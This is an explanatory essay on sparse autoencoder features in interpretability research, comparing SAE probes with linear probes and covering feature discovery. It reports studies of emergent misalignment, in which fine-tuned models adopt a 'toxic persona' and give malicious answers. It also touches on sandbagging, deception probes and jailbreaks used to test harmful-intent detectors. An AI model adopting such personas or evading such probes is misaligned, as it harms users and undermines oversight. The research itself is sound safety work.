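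### Green, grue and the choice of features

Even if equivalent statements always have the same support, someone still has to decide which statements to generalise from. Goodman argued that this is the real problem of induction. His best-known example uses the invented word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, we expect those first examined after that date to be green, but if we infer that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue.

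"Grue" has an explicit definition, so adding it to our language lets us prove nothing new about colours or emeralds. Yet someone who generalised with it would make different predictions from the same evidence. The date in its definition isn't enough to show that "grue" is artificial, because the definition of "green" would also have to mention the date if we started with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" (green and blue swapped). Goodman proposes that we prefer words like "green" because people have used them successfully in many past predictions. He calls such words *entrenched*.

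Features present the same choice. Suppose that input A in our original table mentions coffee and inputs B and C do not. The predicate N, which is true when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, matches these facts, and so does K, which is true when a₂ exceeds 0.6. Both have explicit definitions, and neither implies anything new about activations. But for a new text with activations of 0.7 and 0.5, N is true and K is false. A researcher who infers that texts mention coffee exactly when N is true will expect this one to mention coffee, and a researcher who infers the same about K will not. The deception probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-playing scenarios had this problem, since it worked well on the scenarios but poorly on sandbagging.

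Calling N "coffee" can make the choice look safer than it is. The word "coffee" is entrenched because people have used it in many predictions about drinks, shops and texts. The condition a₁ + a₂ > 1 has no such history, and naming it "coffee" doesn't make it more reliable.

The choice of features can change an algorithm's predictions too. Suppose the training data for the two on-off neurons omits the case where both are on. The target is 0 when both are off and 1 when exactly one is on. The only linear rule on a₁ and a₂ that fits this data exactly is a₁ + a₂. For the missing case it gives 2, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is "yes".

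If we define g = a₁ + a₂ − 2f and give it to the algorithm as a third input, many linear rules fit the data, because g equals a₁ + a₂ in all three training cases. A common way to choose among them is to minimise the total size of the weights. This total is 2 for the rule a₁ + a₂ and 1 for the rule that uses g alone, so training selects the rule that uses g. In the missing case g is 0, so the prediction changes to "no".

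Since g is a function of a₁ and a₂, its definition adds no fact about either neuron. Naming g corrected the prediction if the target was "exactly one neuron is on", but made a correct prediction wrong if the target was "at least one neuron is on", which fits the training data just as well.

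## Whether named features improve prediction in practice

Giving a learning algorithm a new feature can make its predictions better or worse, as the example of the two on-off neurons showed. Several groups have tested this with real SAE features by training some probes on the features and others on the activations, using the same labelled texts. SAE features seldom helped when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect, but they have been more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for.

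### Probes on features and probes on activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with methods that use the activations directly, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page, and used the activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The competing methods were an ordinary linear probe, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest-neighbour matching, decision trees and a small neural network.

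Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports only the best will probably overstate the benefit, because the top score is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and they measured that choice on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. This can happen because validation scores are noisy, so a worse method sometimes looks best.

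Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average improvement from SAE features even when labels were scarce or unreliable, which is when the features seemed more likely to help. This held with as few as two training examples, with classes as small as 5% of the data, and with up to half of the training labels flipped. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier.

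SAE probes also often did worse than linear probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because the feature does not activate on the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the chat version of the same Gemma model to detect whether a user intends harm. They added *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests, then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. Probes on five or more SAE features came close to it on familiar data but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar data. The team had expected SAE features to do well on unfamiliar data because they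 thought a probe limited to a few features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Using these instead of the original activations lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction error must therefore contain some of the information that identifies harmful intent. After this project and similar results from other groups, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

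These results could mean either that SAEs fail to find a network's true features or that even the true features would be no better for probing than raw activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) separates these explanations by using artificial activations built from known features and testing whether SAEs can detect when each of 4,096 common features is present. An SAE that had found the true features would do this perfectly. The best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained on the right answers averaged 0.974. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation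 in the activations. So at least part of the problem is that current SAEs miss true features.

Two other papers report similar results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that SAE features for detecting malicious prompts are, like raw activations, prone to pick up quirks of particular datasets. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares SAE features with raw activations in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A probe on activations detected strands, a common element of protein structure, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single SAE feature scored 0.51. For helices, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73. A probe on all the SAE features kept about 97% of the raw probe's score in the same part of the model, so the SAE had preserved most of the information about strands even though no single feature matched the label "strand" well.

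### Where reported gains come from

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report better results for SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. On toxic comments, probes on SAE features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on activations.

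However, the two kinds of probe did not use the same parts of each text. For each SAE feature, Gallifant and colleagues added up its values over every token and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. The probes on activations received only the last token. Combining values from many tokens in this way is called *pooling*, and Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much it can change the outcome:

| SAE probe uses | Competing probes use | SAE probe wins |
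|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of tasks |
| Highest value of each feature over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Pooling only the SAE features across tokens made them beat the competing probes nearly nine times as often. More than half of that advantage disappeared when the competing probes could also use every token.

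Taking each neuron's highest value is the obvious way to pool raw activations, but it works poorly. In the two-neuron layer, suppose one text has two tokens with activations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and another has two tokens with (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). Each neuron's highest value is 0.9 in both texts, so a probe on the pooled neurons can't distinguish them. But the feature f = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) stays at 0 in the first text and reaches 0.8 in the second. A learned weighting can also separate the texts by giving more weight to tokens where a₁ + a₂ is high. A fair comparison therefore has to let the probe on activations learn its own direction before pooling.

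The pooled feature contains information that the pooled neurons lack, but the activations at both tokens together contain all of it. Since the last token's activations almost surely determine the whole prompt, pooling mainly makes information about earlier tokens easier for a linear probe to use.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) also report positive results in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, and their tests help separate the effect of pooling from that of the encoder. They studied GPT-4o on tasks such as detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. They recommend SAE probes over probes on raw activations when there isn't enough computing power to run the model again on a special prompt. They used each feature's highest value over the tokens, then repeated the test with the weighted sums that the encoder computes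 before it sets small values to zero. The two versions did equally well, so the encoder's nonlinear step did not produce the gain.

The evidence from other tests is similar. Kantamneni and colleagues trained neural networks and decision trees, which can compute nonlinear functions of the activations without an SAE, so an SAE's encoder is less of an advantage to a practitioner who has them. They also tried Gallifant and colleagues' method of recording only whether each feature is on, which made no significant difference.

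The SAE's training data is a more plausible source of the gain on GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, none of it chosen for the detection tasks. A probe on raw activations has to learn a useful direction from the labelled examples alone, at most a few thousand for harassment and violence, while the SAE provides directions learned from far more text. To confirm this explanation, a researcher would have to give the raw-activation probe another way to learn from the same unlabelled text.

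Unlabelled data should help most when labels are few, but the tests with as few as two labelled examples showed no average gain. Researchers also have simpler ways to use plentiful data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positive ones, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the improvement was 0.007 or less. A test of SAE features with few positive examples should therefore let both the SAE method and its baseline use all the negative examples.

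SAE features have transferred less well to new conditions, even in the favourable study. When Gallifant and colleagues trained probes on English comments and tested them on Spanish, Russian and German ones, F1 scores were 15% to 20% lower than for probes trained in the test language. The full set of SAE features had the highest scores in some transfer tests, but a small selection of features did better on average.

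They also found that a probe using features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter model would answer a question correctly, nearly as well as one using the larger model's own features. They suggest that small models could therefore help to oversee large ones. But both models were given the same question, so the probe may just have learned which questions are hard.

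### Putting the formula back into the probe

None of these gains conflicts with the proof that a feature's formula is conservative. Suppose a probe on f outperforms a linear probe trained on a₁ and a₂, and that it answers "yes" when 2f − 0.5 exceeds 0. Then f must exceed 0.25, which happens exactly when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1.25. Someone who had never heard of f could use this condition and make the same predictions on every input. The condition could already be written in the base vocabulary, but training on raw activations had produced a different one.

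If the features are pooled across tokens, replacing them with their definitions gives a formula that contains the activations at every token. Comparing pooled features with last-token activations is then partly a comparison of two base vocabularies, and the pooled features use the larger one.

Labels can contribute information that formulas lack. In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues chose eight features for a task and asked a language model to rank them by how relevant their labels sounded. For the "living room" task, the model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, though a third task seemed to need all eight. The eight formulas alone would not have shown which feature was irrelevant to living rooms.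 The ranking relied on the labels' English meanings and assumed that the labels described the features correctly.

That assumption can fail. Another feature's formula detected whether a place was in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone choosing features by their labels would probably have discarded it.

Words can improve prediction more directly if they are part of the network's input, because they then change its activations, which a feature's label never does. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained violence, then trained a probe on the activations that followed the question. They recommend this *prompted probing* over SAE features when enough computing power is available, because it needs fewer labelled examples and generalises well.

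### When nobody knows what to look for

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the category first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the poor results. To detect a known category, a researcher can train a probe for it, and the SAE only adds a step that loses information. But a probe doesn't help with a question such as "What makes people click on a headline?", because the researcher doesn't know which category to train it on. An SAE provides a long list of candidates to search. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know predicts clicks.

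Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method. They used a language model to compute a list of numbers for each text as a whole, and trained an SAE on these lists. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks, and had a language model label each one. Each label became a hypothesis about the texts. They tried this on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of the 60 hypotheses the method produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked drew more engagement, and headlines that put a question to the reader drew less. Some of the findings on two of the datasets had not appeared in earlier detailed studies.

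The numbers computed from a headline do not imply anything about how many people will click on it, so these conclusions required outside data. They also required labels that fit. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a poor fit can matter. Take an outcome between 0 and 1, and let S(feature) be the difference in its average between texts where the feature is on and texts where it is off, ignoring the sign. Let S(label) be the same difference between texts that fit the label and texts that don't. Then:

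|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m)/r

Here m is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts with the feature on that fit the label, and the share of texts fitting the label that turn the feature on. r is the smaller of the share of all texts that leave the feature off and the share of all texts that don't fit the label. Usually r is close to 1 because most features are rarely on.

Suppose a feature has a difference of 0.3 in engagement, m is 0.9 and r is 0.95. The right-hand side is then about 0.11, so the label must have a difference of at least 0.19. If m is only 0.7, the right-hand side is about 0.32, and the label might not predict engagement at all. Features that turn on for only half of the texts their labels cover, like some of those Tian and colleagues found, give no useful guarantee.

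A poor label matters less here than in detection because the researcher can test it separately. Peng and colleagues point out that once there is a hypothesis about surprise, a person or a language model can mark which headlines mention surprise and compare their engagement directly. The final claim is about headlines and clicks and doesn't involve the feature. But anyone who searches many features will find some that predict the outcome by chance. If 1,000 useless features each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines the search for hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them.

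Some discoveries concern the network itself. Peng and colleagues describe a case in which a language model had written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to write a rhyming line. Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the next line ended with "rabbit". The new conclusion, which researchers confirmed by intervening on the model, was that it plans its rhymes in advance. In principle, the model's behaviour under any change to its activations follows from its weights, so this conclusion needed much less outside data than the one about headlines. The label had to be precise, because a feature that was active for all animals would not have shown that the model was planning a particular rhyme.

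SAEs can reveal flaws in a dataset, but other methods can too. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, and found that only their harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by running an ordinary linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the places where its score was highest. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it offers many separate candidates at once, often already labelled.

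Peng and colleagues accept that someone could agree with their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. This is a reasonable worry for safety research, where people often know they want to detect deception or harmful intent. But unknown causes of known behaviour also matter for safety.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Researchers had found that a language model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause in GPT-4o. They trained versions of the model on insecure code and on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, then measured how much each feature's average value on 44 test questions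 had risen during this training. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour.

The strongest feature was highly active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues labelled it "toxic persona". They concluded that GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate such characters in its original training. Training on bad advice then strengthened this persona, because the persona makes bad advice more likely, and the model also showed more of the persona's other behaviour as a result.

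The activations show that the feature rose, but on their own they do not show that the rise caused the malicious answers, or that "toxic persona" describes the feature correctly. Steering provided evidence of causation, since raising the feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained versions. Wang and colleagues needed a standard from outside the activations to classify answers as malicious, and they had another language model apply it. Some support for the label came from a different model, o3-mini, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona after the researchers rewarded the model for bad answers.

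The "toxic persona" label covers only some of what went wrong. Steering with that feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training data also raised the activation of different combinations of features.

The feature also provided a possible early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it rose substantially, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only in models trained on more bad examples, with mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A researcher who saw the feature rise could have predicted that a larger share of bad examples would cause misalignment. But the model trained on 5% bad examples may have had rare faults that the test questions missed,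 or it may have been harmless and the warning a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it reliably, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. But they don't know whether they could have identified the features that cause misbehaviour without knowing what misbehaviour to test for.

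Later work supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four openly available models and found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona's directions before any harmful training, which is better evidence that they already existed. It also notes that other researchers had found nearly the same direction in several separately trained models by studying activations. The SAE was therefore not strictly necessary, although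 Wang and colleagues report that it let them progress faster than simpler methods did.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Scientists can also use features to learn about the subject a model was trained on. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA built by the company Prima Mente, can help to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that nine SAE features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting the disease, and that all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the model to rely mostly on *methylation*, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes are active, because previous research had linked methylation to the disease.

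Ordinary probes had already shown that Pleiades represents both methylation and fragment length. The SAE added evidence about which of them the disease classifier relies on. Goodfire needed the model's weights and activations, and the length of each fragment, to reach that conclusion. The further claim that fragment lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's needed diagnoses of real patients.

Goodfire tested this claim with a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades or the SAE. Goodfire started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people, and tested the classifier on 25 people from another study. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for one based on methylation and 0.54 for one based on which types of cell the DNA came from. Combining all three raised the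 AUROC to 0.84.

With only 25 people in the test, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. The combined classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't just picking up general signs of brain disease. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might still reflect how the samples were collected or some other difference between the groups.

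Goodfire's *Life Sciences* nevertheless calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). That is premature until the result holds up in more patients. Larger studies are under way, and they can test the hypothesis by measuring fragment lengths directly, whether or not the SAE's features were the right way to describe Pleiades.
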